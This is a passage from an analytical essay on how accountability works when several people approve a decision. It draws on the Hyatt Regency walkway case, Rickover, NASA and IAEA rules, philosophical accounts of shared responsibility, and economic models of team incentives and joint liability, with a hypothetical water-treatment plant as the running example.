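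There were later chances to catch the error. In August 1979 the owner's inspection agency inspected bolted connections but noted that it could not reach the hanging walkways. Then part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended bridges and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the atrium roof steel. The architect's log for 30 October 1979 mentions a report that workers were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of something the team inspecting the atrium connections had said.

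By then the drawings carried several stamps, so a reader of the file would have assumed that several people had looked at the connection. The court remarked that the weakness of the original drawings might not have mattered if anyone had meaningfully reviewed the shop drawings.

### Why the engineers could not pass responsibility to the fabricator

In February 1984 the state board that licenses engineers filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and found grounds for discipline. The board then revoked all three certificates. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. It reversed only a finding of misconduct against Gillum over the atrium review, because the complaint had not charged him with it.

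Gillum's argument was also that accountability should follow control. He testified that another engineer had directed the shop drawings, and that he could not accept responsibility for what Havens's employees did because he had no authority over them. He and Duncan added that engineers customarily rely on fabricators to design some connections.

The court relied mainly on the statute. Under it, an engineer who seals any plan for a project becomes responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attaches a signed and sealed statement that specifies which documents he takes responsibility for and disclaims the others. Gillum had made no such statement. The court called the resulting duty "non-delegable" and held that professional custom could not override the law.

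The court also considered that the licensing law exempted employees of steel fabricators, so the board could not discipline them. If engineers could pass responsibility to a fabricator, they could pass it to people who did not have to answer to the board. The court found it inconceivable that the legislature had intended this. In Bovens's terms, the transfer would have left an actor without a forum, at least for the licensing of engineers.

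Gillum's argument is weak even without the statute. He could not tell Havens's staff how to draw, but his firm could refuse to approve their drawings, including the ones that contained the fatal connection.

Under the ruling, an engineer may have a fabricator design a connection if the drawings make this clear, but the engineer still answers for whether the connection is adequate. A dispatcher who has a colleague sign the release is in much the same position. Missouri's law also let an engineer limit his responsibility at the outset by disclaiming particular documents. This is much fairer to everyone else than disowning them after an accident, because a reader of the plans can see which documents someone else must still answer for.

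A project engineer, his supervisor and their firm all lost their certificates over a single connection. Neither engineer's responsibility reduced the other's. Part of the case against Gillum was vicarious, so he had to answer for Duncan's failures regardless of his own conduct. The commission also found him grossly negligent in his own right for sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. Only this finding matches concurrent accountability, because it concerns Gillum's own approval. An organisation can adopt concurrent accountability without making supervisors answer vicariously for everything their staff do.

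The case also doesn't show every approver being held accountable for the walkways, because the complaint concerned only the engineers, even though the architect and the contractor had stamped the shop drawings too. It is useful as a precedent for the rule that an engineer who approves another company's work remains responsible for it.

The court held that the engineers could be disciplined from the moment their design went into the building with their approval, whether or not it later fell or hurt anyone. They were accountable for specifying ordinary steel for the rods instead of the required high-strength steel, even though the rods had not failed. According to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, people suing engineers and architects have often cited the case to argue that a seal creates a duty for which they can claim damages. The court's reasoning is of limited help to them,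 because the court distinguished disciplinary proceedings, which protect the public, from a civil claim for negligence, in which the claimant must prove that the negligence caused the damage.

### Rickover's two demands

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for 34 years, made perhaps the best-known statement that people cannot pass responsibility on. *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* (Cantonwine, 2014) dates it to testimony before Congress in 1961. Rickover said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." He held that a person who delegates or disclaims responsibility still has it. This part of his statement matches the concurrent model.

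But Rickover began by saying that responsibility can "only reside and inhere in a single individual". He ended by saying that if no one can name the person who must answer for a failure, then nobody was ever really responsible. That sounds much more like the transferred model, since it is hard to see how people could share a responsibility that only one of them can hold.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "a single individual" as a contrast with an organisation. On this reading, only the people in a committee or department can be responsible, not the body itself, and there may be several of them. But this doesn't quite fit the rest of what Rickover said and did.

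In *Doing a Job*, Rickover (1982) describes taking over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, where one man was in charge of design, another of production, a third of maintenance and a fourth of money. Design problems showed up in production, and production errors showed up in maintenance. He put one man in charge of everything to do with each area of equipment, after which, he recalled, "I knew exactly at whom to point". He also warned that shared responsibility easily leads to no one being responsible.

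Yet in the same speech he insisted that a manager who gives subordinates responsibility "remains ultimately responsible" and must take the blame for their mistakes. He said that no one involved in a job can give up responsibility for its success, and that all work should also go through an independent and impartial review. So the man he could point to had a superior who was also accountable for his mistakes, and reviewers who were accountable for their own work.

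The two demands are compatible if naming one person does not clear everyone else of responsibility. Rickover wanted one individual to answer for the whole job, so that problems between design and production belonged to somebody. He would ask that person first, but he did not want the appointment to release that person's superiors.

Rickover was also hostile to the way responsibility often lapses, without any handover, when people change jobs. The Defense Department moved its officers to new posts every few years, often before the results of their work were clear, and each newcomer could blame his predecessor. At the water plant, a director who has moved to another company by the time a sensor fails may escape questions because nobody thinks to call her. Rickover's remedy was to keep people in their jobs and to write important decisions down, so that others could find out years later what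 the decision-makers had considered.

Rickover's principles are the maxims of a successful and unusually forceful manager working in an unusual setting, and they do not prove that his way of organising work was safer. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history that reprints the statement, notes that submariners could not escape from a reactor accident. Rickover therefore wanted every part to be free of error and relied above all on trained and tested people. He also boasted of having no organisation charts or formal job descriptions. That may work when some forty key people report frequently to one demanding admiral, but most organisations would have to write down who is responsible.

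### The same duty for everyone or a separate duty for each layer

The captain and the dispatcher must each be satisfied before departure that the flight is safe. If they release it into a forecast storm, neither can avoid responsibility by saying that the other was supposed to check the weather. In spaceflight and nuclear power, each layer more often has a separate duty.

NASA's requirements for managing spaceflight programmes, NPR 7120.5F (2021), require three parties to act before a programme can go ahead with a residual risk to human safety. A residual risk is one that remains after engineers have taken the precautions they intend to take. The technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health with funding independent of the programme, must concur that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits. The risk takers, such as the astronauts or someone who speaks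 for them, must consent to it. The programme, project or operations manager must then formally accept it.

The technical authority answers for a technical judgement, and the manager answers for the decision to proceed. An astronaut's consent is also necessary, which makes her an approving layer, but she hardly owes anyone an answer for agreeing to risk her own life. If the analysis behind the risk estimate was wrong, she can fairly say that the analysis was not her job, and her consent does not excuse the people whose job it was. The people who drink the water plant's water also bear a risk, but nobody asks for their consent, which is a reason to expect more of those who approve the risk for them.

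NASA's requirements also state that technical authorities do not diminish the manager's responsibilities. The manager remains responsible for the safe conduct of the whole programme, however many specialists have concurred. Without that provision, a manager could treat the specialists' concurrence as a transfer of responsibility and say that the engineers had cleared the risk.

Nuclear regulation has a similar provision for companies. The first principle in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives the prime responsibility for safety to the person or organisation responsible for the facility. For a power station, this is normally the licensee, the company licensed to run it. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the lifetime of the facility and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have their own responsibilities.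 Under the agency's separate requirements for governments, complying with the regulator's rules does not relieve the licensee of its prime responsibility.

A nuclear regulator is in some ways the most powerful approving layer, because it can refuse a licence, but its approval does not remove the licensee's duty. The principle also places the heaviest responsibility on the organisation that controls the whole facility, whereas transfer by default would place it on the control-room worker who makes the last adjustment.

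Both arrangements are concurrent, since no approval releases anyone else from responsibility. When several people have the same duty, each may assume that another has looked, whereas separate duties may leave a necessary task that nobody takes on. Duncan and Havens each thought that designing the Hyatt connection was the other's job. More signatures would have helped only if one of the signatories had understood that he was responsible for establishing the connection's strength.

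Someone therefore also needs to answer for how separate duties fit together. In Missouri this was the engineer who sealed the plans, at NASA it is the programme manager, and at a nuclear plant it is the licensee. The three approvers at the water plant are separately responsible for the sensor, the day's range and the single command. None of these duties covers whether a faulty sensor, a wide range and a screen with two buttons could together let a dangerous dose through. The engineering director is best placed to answer for that, because she approved the system as a whole. If the plant gives her this duty, it will add to what she answers for without reducing what the supervisor and the operator answer for.

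## Whether responsibility is divided among approvers or held in full by each

The concurrent model gives the engineering director an extra duty without reducing her colleagues' responsibility, which assumes that the total amount of responsibility can grow. Many people assume instead that each bad outcome carries a fixed amount, so the more responsibility the director bears for a wrong dose, the less is left for the supervisor and the operator. On that view the concurrent model looks impossible, because three people cannot each bear all of it.

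Philosophers debate this question in terms of responsibility for an outcome, which is not quite the same as accountability. A person can owe an explanation for a harm even if the explanation shows that she was not responsible for it. But responsibility is one of the main reasons to demand an explanation, so if one person's responsibility left none for the others, there would be less reason to question them.

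### The pie fallacy

People often talk about responsibility as though it were a substance they could divide or pass on. Some therapists use this idea to relieve guilt. A patient draws a circle, divides it among everyone who played a part in an event, and finds that her own slice is smaller than she had thought.

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because other people are responsible too. Alex Kaiserman, who in 2021 called the opposing view the "pie fallacy", defends a principle he calls individualism. On this principle, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. On his account, the connection has three parts: how far the person's act caused the outcome, how freely they acted, and whether they could have foreseen it.

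Other people can still change those facts. If somebody slips a man a drug that makes him violent, he is not responsible for the injuries he then causes, because he had no control over what he did. His lack of control is a fact about him, even though someone else caused it.

Individualism is compatible with a proper handover. Munich's connection to the Tupolev ended when Munich could no longer direct the aircraft. The director, however, is still connected to the wrong dose after the operator's approval, because she accepted the sensor.

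### Two gunmen and one death

Zimmerman and Kaiserman both test the pie picture on killings. In the simplest case, one gunman shoots a man dead. In a second, two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. In a third, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him, though neither gunman knows this.

When either bullet would have been enough to kill the man, both philosophers consider the first gunman just as responsible as if he had fired alone. He did the same thing either way. If a fixed amount of responsibility for the death were divided between the gunmen, he would be less responsible because a stranger also fired, which is hard to believe.

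Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about the hardy victim, who dies only if hit by both bullets. Zimmerman thinks the first gunman is still fully responsible. Any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that one of these conditions is another person's act. Kaiserman replies that we treat the missing vest as background but the second bullet as a cause. On his view, the first gunman only contributed to the death, so he is less responsible than a lone killer, but his responsibility does not depend on anyone else's. It would be the same if the second gun had gone off by itself.

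The approvals at the water plant resemble the case of the hardy victim, because no single approval was enough to release the dose. On Zimmerman's view, each approver can be fully responsible for the dose. On Kaiserman's view, each approver's responsibility depends on which of the other approvals count as background, and he thinks we usually treat normal or proper conduct as background. If the operator did what any sensible operator would have done with the number on her screen, the director's acceptance of a bad sensor was enough, against that background, to cause the wrong dose. If the operator approved an absurd number, her approval counts as a separate cause, and the director is less responsible than if the operator had acted sensibly.

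An approver can answer in full for her own approval even if it was only part of the cause, so concurrent accountability does not require Zimmerman to be right about this.

### When someone else acts later

The law has long treated a later act by another person as able to reduce an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility, which seems to support transferred accountability. Kaiserman examines this idea with the case of a man who plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. Another enemy of the victim happens to walk past and relights it. The first man seems less responsible for the death than if his own flame had reached the bomb, so one might conclude that the second man has relieved him of responsibility.

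But suppose that lightning relit the fuse. The first man's responsibility seems reduced here too, although lightning cannot take any of it from him. Kaiserman concludes that it is reduced because his lighting the fuse was not enough to cause the explosion, not because the second man is responsible. Zimmerman also thinks intervening people are not special, but he tentatively suggests that their acts matter because such acts are hard to foresee. Kaiserman's explanation seems better, because a man who plants a bomb foresees the death no matter who lights the fuse.

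The director approved the system so that the plant would use it, and a supervisor who approves a plan for the day is using it as intended. The supervisor's approval is less like relighting a fuse that has gone out than like chasing a horse that has bolted from a paddock someone negligently left open. If a man gets hurt in the chase, and chasing the horse was a normal thing to do, Kaiserman's account leaves the person who left the paddock open fully responsible.

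Operators sometimes claim that responsibility moved up to whoever gave them their instructions. Kaiserman discusses a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from ten people and kills one person on another track. He considers the man responsible, though perhaps deserving of praise, even if a villain sent the trolley knowing the man would divert it, because the man faces the same choice for the same reasons as he would if the trolley had run away by accident. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the responsibility shifts to the villain. The man would not be responsible if the villain had hypnotised him into pulling the switch, because his own reasons would have played no part. An operator whose director pressed her to keep the pumps running may have an excellent justification, but she is still responsible, along with the director.

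### "Someone else would have done it"

An approver may also argue that if she had refused, a colleague would have approved. This is often true in a large organisation, because one official can usually replace another. Thompson explains why it cannot count as an excuse. It relies on the idea that the colleague would then have been responsible, but the colleague could say the same about the next person, and so on through the department. Accepting the excuse for one of them would therefore mean accepting it for all of them.

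The excuse relies on a common test of causation, under which an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson adopts a looser test from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is also a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome. He also recommends describing outcomes precisely. It may be hard to identify anyone who caused the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

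Thompson nevertheless believes that individual responsibility cannot account for all the harm of a great disaster, because the harm exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. He is surely right that no punishment of individuals could match such a harm. But this is a problem for responsibility only if everyone's responsibility must add up to the size of the harm, as the pie picture assumes. His remedy is sensible in any case. He would appoint overseers who answer for finding and correcting faults in an organisation's structure, much as the director could answer for the water plant's whole system.

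### Full answers from an AI agent's user and its provider

Baum and colleagues apply Zimmerman's point to AI agents. In their example, a research group leader's agent handles her correspondence and might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader must answer for her instructions to the agent and her review of its work. If her instructions were reasonable but the agent could not follow them because of how its provider had built it, the provider must answer as well. Each must answer in full, even though the other is also answerable. Baum and colleagues think the remaining problem, deciding in what order to question everyone who must answer, is manageable.

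They call the obligation "strict moral answerability". The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where a person can commit some offences without intention, recklessness or negligence. The research leader owes an answer even if she was not at fault, as does a plant director who tested her system flawlessly. The collaborator whose manuscript leaked has standing to demand that answer even if the leader cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

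This supports holding both the water plant and the company that built its agent answerable. It does not settle the case of the three approvers, because Baum and colleagues do not extend their account to several people who share oversight. Extending it looks easier when each person has a separate duty that defines what she must answer for, and harder when people share one role. If a captain and a dispatcher must both be satisfied about the weather, someone still has to work out how far each may rely on the other's check.

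### How many changes would make one approval decisive

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on a person's responsibility for an outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's choice. Someone whose choice was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0.

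Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. If five of his supporters had voted the other way, he would have won 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could then have changed the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was instead 6–5, each of his six supporters was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

At the water plant, all three people approved the dose. Their scores depend on the rule for releasing it.

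| Rule for releasing the dose | *k* for each approver | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the three must approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one approval is enough | 2 | 1/3 |

Under majority rule, one person would have to switch sides, making the vote 2–1, before each remaining approval became decisive. When everyone has a veto, each approval is already decisive, because a single refusal would have stopped the dose. Every approver's score is therefore 1, and adding more approvers with vetoes doesn't change it.

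When each approver has a veto, their decisions are redundant only if more than one of them refuses. If all three had refused, any one refusal would have been enough to keep the dose from the pumps, so each approver would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/3 for stopping it. An approver who lets a dose through can't claim that her decision was redundant, because her refusal would have stopped the dose whatever the others did.

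This holds only if the operator's veto can stop the dose. If her "reject" button only records a comment and the dose goes out anyway, no change in the others' choices would make hers decisive, and her degree of responsibility is 0.

Under this measure, a person is also still responsible for an outcome even if someone else would have caused it. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy's degree of responsibility is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the calculation may include the possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses.

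These scores add up to 3 for the three approvers with vetoes and to 11/6 for the eleven voters, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Halpern (2014) warns in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

Kaiserman nevertheless accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy. Their measure and his account give different results for the first gunman in both cases with two bullets.

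| Case | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gunman | Full | Full | 1 |
| Two gunmen, either bullet enough | Full | Full | 1/2 |
| Two gunmen, both bullets needed | Full | Partial | 1 |

Kaiserman cites Chockler and Halpern's admission that someone who votes with the majority in a 100–99 vote may feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1–0 vote, although both get a score of 1. He thinks this shows that their intuitions about voting come from the pie picture. He has a point about the case in which either bullet was enough, because it is odd to call a man half as responsible for a killing when his own bullet was sufficient. But Chockler and Halpern's formula does not divide responsibility up, because its scores have no fixed total. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Understood that way, the measure shows how close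 a person came to being able to change the outcome alone, which is useful to know about an approver.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the measure as qualitatively matching how people allocate responsibility. Halpern still calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives, including one in which the score halves with each change needed. That would reduce each voter's score in the 11–0 vote from 1/6 to 1/32, but each of three approvers with vetoes would still score 1.

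Zimmerman, Kaiserman, and Chockler and Halpern disagree about how responsible the director is for a dose that needed all three approvals. The operator's later approval does not remove her responsibility on any of their accounts.

### What each approver knew

The director, the supervisor and the operator can all have a degree of responsibility of 1 while knowing very different things. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

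"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

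Suppose the director of the water plant knows that nobody has tested the sensor and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being faulty. The operator has good reason to trust the sensor and puts the chance of a fault at one in a thousand. Assume that a faulty sensor always leads to a wrong dose if all three approve. If both expect everyone else to approve, the director's degree of blame is 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 and the operator's is 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001. They are equally responsible for the dose, but the director is 200 times as much to blame.

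An approver can lower her degree of blame by believing that others will catch her mistakes. If the director expects her colleagues to stop nine out of ten wrong doses, she sees only a one-in-fifty chance that her approval will lead to a patient getting a wrong dose, and her degree of blame falls to 0.02. This seems to be the dilution that the vetoes were supposed to prevent.

Asking what she ought to have believed avoids this. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what he knew, but high given what he should have known from the medical literature and a blood pressure test. The director likewise should have known that her colleagues had no means of detecting a bad sensor, so her degree of blame returns to about 0.2.

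Thompson applies a similar standard to officials. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be responsible for a particular mistake without having foreseen it if mistakes of that kind were likely.

Standards like this can be hard to enforce. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people, a manslaughter case against seven employees collapsed. Prosecutors could not prove that the defendants knew about earlier sailings with open doors, and the company's poor internal communications apparently helped the defence. Kaiserman suggests that responsibility in such cases may be traceable to people who failed to correct the organisation's faults earlier. At the water plant, this would mean asking who should have made sure the operator knew the results of sensor tests, or knew that there were none.

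Investigators also have to avoid judging in hindsight. After the accident everyone knows that the sensor was faulty, and based on that knowledge the director and the operator would each have a degree of blame of 1. It is fairer to judge each of them by what she should have known when she approved the dose.

### Fairness to people who did nothing wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* records the objection that holding groups responsible is unfair and violates principles of individual responsibility. This would be a good objection to punishing everyone at the water plant for a wrong dose. Concurrent accountability is less vulnerable to it, because each approver answers only for what she approved.

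But having to answer is a burden even for people who did nothing wrong. An operator may spend months preparing for an inquiry that finds no fault in her conduct. Thompson worries about unfair sanctions on people who could not have prevented the outcome, and a long investigation can feel much like a sanction. The plant should therefore keep its demands in proportion to what each person could have done. A short written account may be enough from an operator who had only a number and two buttons to work with, while the director should expect detailed questions about the sensor. Releasing the director from having to answer would spare her this burden, but the operator would then face the inquiry alone.

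Assigning no individual responsibility also has a drawback. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and one of its chairs explained that a list of culpable officials would have torn the commission apart. Thompson understands the political reasoning but thinks an inquiry that ignores individual responsibility gives future decision makers inadequate guidance.

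### Dividing the compensation

When customers of the water plant claim compensation, the total to be divided is fixed, because the payments should add up to what the customers lost. Kaiserman treats this as a separate question from responsibility. The amount one person must pay may well depend on who else is responsible, even if her degree of responsibility does not.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between divided and full responsibility with a bottle worth $100. Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it simultaneously, and either rock alone would have broken it, so each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Dividing the damages in that proportion would make each pay $50. Under a standard principle of American tort law, however, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the damage. If Billy has no money, joint and several liability lets the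 owner recover the full $100 from Suzy.

The plant also could not turn degrees of responsibility directly into bills, because its three approvers each have a degree of 1 and together would pay three times the loss. Chockler and Halpern mention work on another definition of responsibility based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Shapley values always add up to the whole, so three approvers with vetoes would get 1/3 each. This is a reasonable starting point for splitting a bill, but it ignores what each approver knew. A director who pays a third of the compensation also still has to explain her whole decision to accept the sensor.

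## How each model changes the care that approvers take

A director who expects to pay only a third of the compensation may take less care. Suppose a wrong dose would cost $9 million, and an extra sensor test would cost the director $20,000 and cut the chance of a wrong dose by 0.5 percentage points. On average the test prevents 0.005 × $9 million = $45,000 of harm, more than twice its cost. The director orders the test if she would bear the whole loss, but skips it if she would bear only a third, because it then saves her just $15,000.

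The supervisor and the operator could each make their own check with the same cost and benefit. Assume the three checks catch different faults, so their benefits add up. If the three approvers would split the loss equally, they all skip their checks, which saves them $60,000 in total and adds $135,000 to the expected harm.

Few approvers pay for accidents out of their own pockets, but they do lose bonuses, promotions and licences. Checking also takes time and sometimes leads to an argument with a manager. The dollar figures stand for whatever an approver would give up to avoid these losses and burdens.

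### Why splitting a fixed loss weakens everyone's effort

An approver carries out the $20,000 check only if a wrong dose would cost her at least $4 million, because 0.005 × $4 million = $20,000. Two approvers who split the $9 million loss equally would pay $4.5 million each, so both would check. If the plant adds a third approver and splits the loss three ways, each would pay $3 million and none would check. Unequal shares can't get all three to check, because the shares would have to total at least $12 million.

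Dividing liability among several people can weaken each one's incentive to prevent harm, which legal scholars call the dilution of liability. *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) describes four bystanders, any of whom could spend $60 to save a victim from a $100 harm. Each expects to pay only $25 if nobody helps, so nobody does. With fifty bystanders, none would spend more than $2.

The general result comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams*, which he circulated in 1981 and published in 1982. He considered a team whose members divide what they produce. They can all see the total but not how hard each person worked. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, sets out the mathematics:

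- *x* is the value of the team's output, which depends on everyone's effort.
- *aᵢ* is member *i*'s effort, and *vᵢ(aᵢ)* is what that effort costs her.
- *sᵢ(x)* is what she receives when the output is *x*.

The team does best when each member works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it adds to the output:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But she stops when a little more effort would cost her as much as it adds to her own pay:

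sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that she receives all of each extra dollar the team produces. The same would have to be true of every other member. But if the team divides exactly what it produces, the members' shares of an extra dollar add up to 1, so this is impossible for a team of two or more.

This derivation assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, but Border shows that a sudden fine below some threshold would not change the result. Because nobody knows who slacked, a fall in output has to cut each person's pay by enough to deter that person from slacking. In a team of *n* people, total pay would have to fall by about *n* times the lost output, but a team that divides exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the lost output.

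The remedy is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the value of the output. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum if the output reaches the best possible level and nothing otherwise. If one person slacks, everyone loses their pay, and someone outside the team keeps the money. Holmström saw this as the role of the principal, the person or firm that employs the team. He suggested that this arrangement gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

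At the water plant, the equivalent remedy would charge each approver the whole loss, so that each receives the full $45,000 benefit of her check. After a wrong dose, the three would together pay $27 million for $9 million of harm. The remedy also assumes that people don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that it does not generally work for people who are averse to risk.

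A $27 million bill would be hard to justify to a court, but many consequences of accountability are not payments. The Missouri board revoked the certificates of two engineers and their firm over the Hyatt connection without anyone having to work out whether the combined penalties matched the harm. Concurrent accountability can therefore preserve each approver's full incentive to take care, whereas dividing compensation weakens it.

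### What it costs to hold everyone to the whole loss

An approver who would bear the whole loss from a wrong dose may gain nothing from approving a correct one. Suppose a dose has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, so the expected harm is $90, and delaying it would cost the plant $5,000. The plant should go ahead, but an operator who pays for wrong doses and not for delays will refuse, and her veto is enough to stop the pumps. The members of Holmström's team don't have this problem, because they also lose their pay if they produce nothing.

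People may take too much care even when their penalties add up to no more than the harm, but they may also take too little. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, describes two factories beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination would cost 10. If one filter is enough to prevent the contamination, one factory should install it, but neither does, because each would rather pay half the damage, which is 5, than 6 for a filter.

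If the lake stays clean only when both factories have filters, prevention costs 12, which is more than the 10 of damage it avoids. But once one factory has installed a filter, the other would be liable for all the damage if it had none, so it installs one too. Both may therefore pay for filters even though the factories and the lake's other users would be better off overall without them. Changing how the law divides the damage does not help, because a factory with a filter pays none of it. Guttel and colleagues propose a legal defence for people who did not take a precaution that was worthwhile only because someone else had been too careful. They also want the law to make it easier for people to coordinate, as the captain and dispatcher of an airliner already do when they discuss the weather before signing.

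Approvers can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else. A ten-page memo on sensor risk may protect the director better at an inquiry than a test would, and it costs less than $20,000. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He cites the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A plant that punishes approvers for gaps in the file will probably get complete files, whether or not the sensors work.

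Finally, approvers may rely on one another's checks. If the director has tested the sensor, a second test by the supervisor might cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $9,000. The supervisor is right to skip it, even if he would bear the whole loss. But he may also skip his test because he wrongly assumes that the director has tested the sensor, while she assumes that he will. Higher penalties give both of them a reason to make sure that someone tests the sensor, but don't assign the test to either of them.

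### Making each approver pay only for her own fault

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, but it differs from Holmström's remedy because the victim collects only once. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) explain in *Joint Tortfeasors* that the one who paid can often recover part of the money from the others through a right of contribution. If people are liable regardless of fault and can all afford to pay, joint and several liability gives them no more reason to take care than charging each for a share, because they still divide one loss.

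A fault standard changes this result. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, developed much of the basis for the economic analysis of several wrongdoers. Kornhauser and Revesz analyze how fault affects two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. Their argument also applies to the water plant. Suppose that an approver is at fault if she skips her $20,000 check, and that those at fault are jointly liable for the harm their checks would have prevented.

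If the supervisor and the operator have made their checks, the director would be the only one at fault for skipping hers. She would face the full $45,000 to save $20,000, so she checks. If all three skip, they add $135,000 to the expected harm. However they divide it, at least one of them pays $45,000 or more to save $20,000, and that person would do better to check and owe nothing. The same reasoning applies if only two skip, so the only stable outcome is that everyone checks.

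The table shows what the director faces if she skips the sensor test while her colleagues make their checks. The last column assumes a wrong dose that her test would have prevented.

| Rule | Director's expected cost of skipping | Does she make the $20,000 check? | Total the approvers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, regardless of fault | $15,000 | No | $9 million |
| Each pays the whole loss, regardless of fault | $45,000 | Yes | $27 million |
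| Those at fault pay, but only a third each | $15,000 | No | $3 million |
| Those at fault pay jointly for the whole loss | $45,000 | Yes | $9 million |

A fault standard with joint liability gives the director the full incentive to take care without requiring total damages that exceed the harm. It avoids Holmström's problem, in which team members can see only their total output, because the court looks at what each person did. It also fits the concurrent model, because a colleague's approval is no defence.

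The forum therefore needs evidence about individual checks. Holmström's lecture shows that an extra piece of information is worth using if and only if it reveals more about what the person did. In his example of burglary insurance, a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, so the insurer should charge her a fixed amount for any break-in and cover the rest. Similarly, a record of the sensor test is strong evidence of how careful the director was, but the number of customers who fell ill may add nothing to it. Other people's results can also be informative. If the same sensor failed at ten plants that had tested it properly, the director looks unlucky rather than careless.

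At the Hyatt, the approval stamps would have looked the same whether or not anyone had calculated the connection's strength, so an investigator needed to ask for the calculations. The standard also has to be right, because approvers will waste money obeying one that demands a $20,000 test to prevent only $5,000 of expected harm.

If all three approvers were careful and the dose was still wrong, none of them is at fault, but someone has to bear the loss. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that legal systems have traditionally placed such losses entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim. The company seems the better choice, since the customers could not have prevented a wrong dose and the company can spread the cost over everyone's water bills.

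### The case for naming one person

Managers often claim that if everyone is responsible, no one is. Admiral Rickover worried about this, and many organisations try to prevent it with responsibility charts. The best-known kind is the RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for doing each task (R), who is accountable for it (A), whom to consult (C) and whom to inform (I). The usual rule is that each task has exactly one A. A chart for the water plant might look like this:

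| Task | Director | Supervisor | Operator | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the sensor | A | I | I | R |
| Set the day's range | C | A, R | I | – |
| Approve each command | – | C | A, R | – |
| Make sure the safeguards work together | A, R | C | C | C |

This chart follows the rule, but three people are accountable for work that led to one wrong dose. The rule would require transferred accountability only if the plant replaced these rows with a single task, such as "dose safely", and put the only A in the operator's column.

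Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, use a mathematical model to work out when naming one person as responsible helps. An employer sets a target for a team that can succeed only if at least two members contribute. Members in turn get the chance to take charge by contributing and asking the others to help, and each can see what the others have already done. The employer sees only whether the team met the target. The model assumes that luck and misunderstandings play no part in the outcome.

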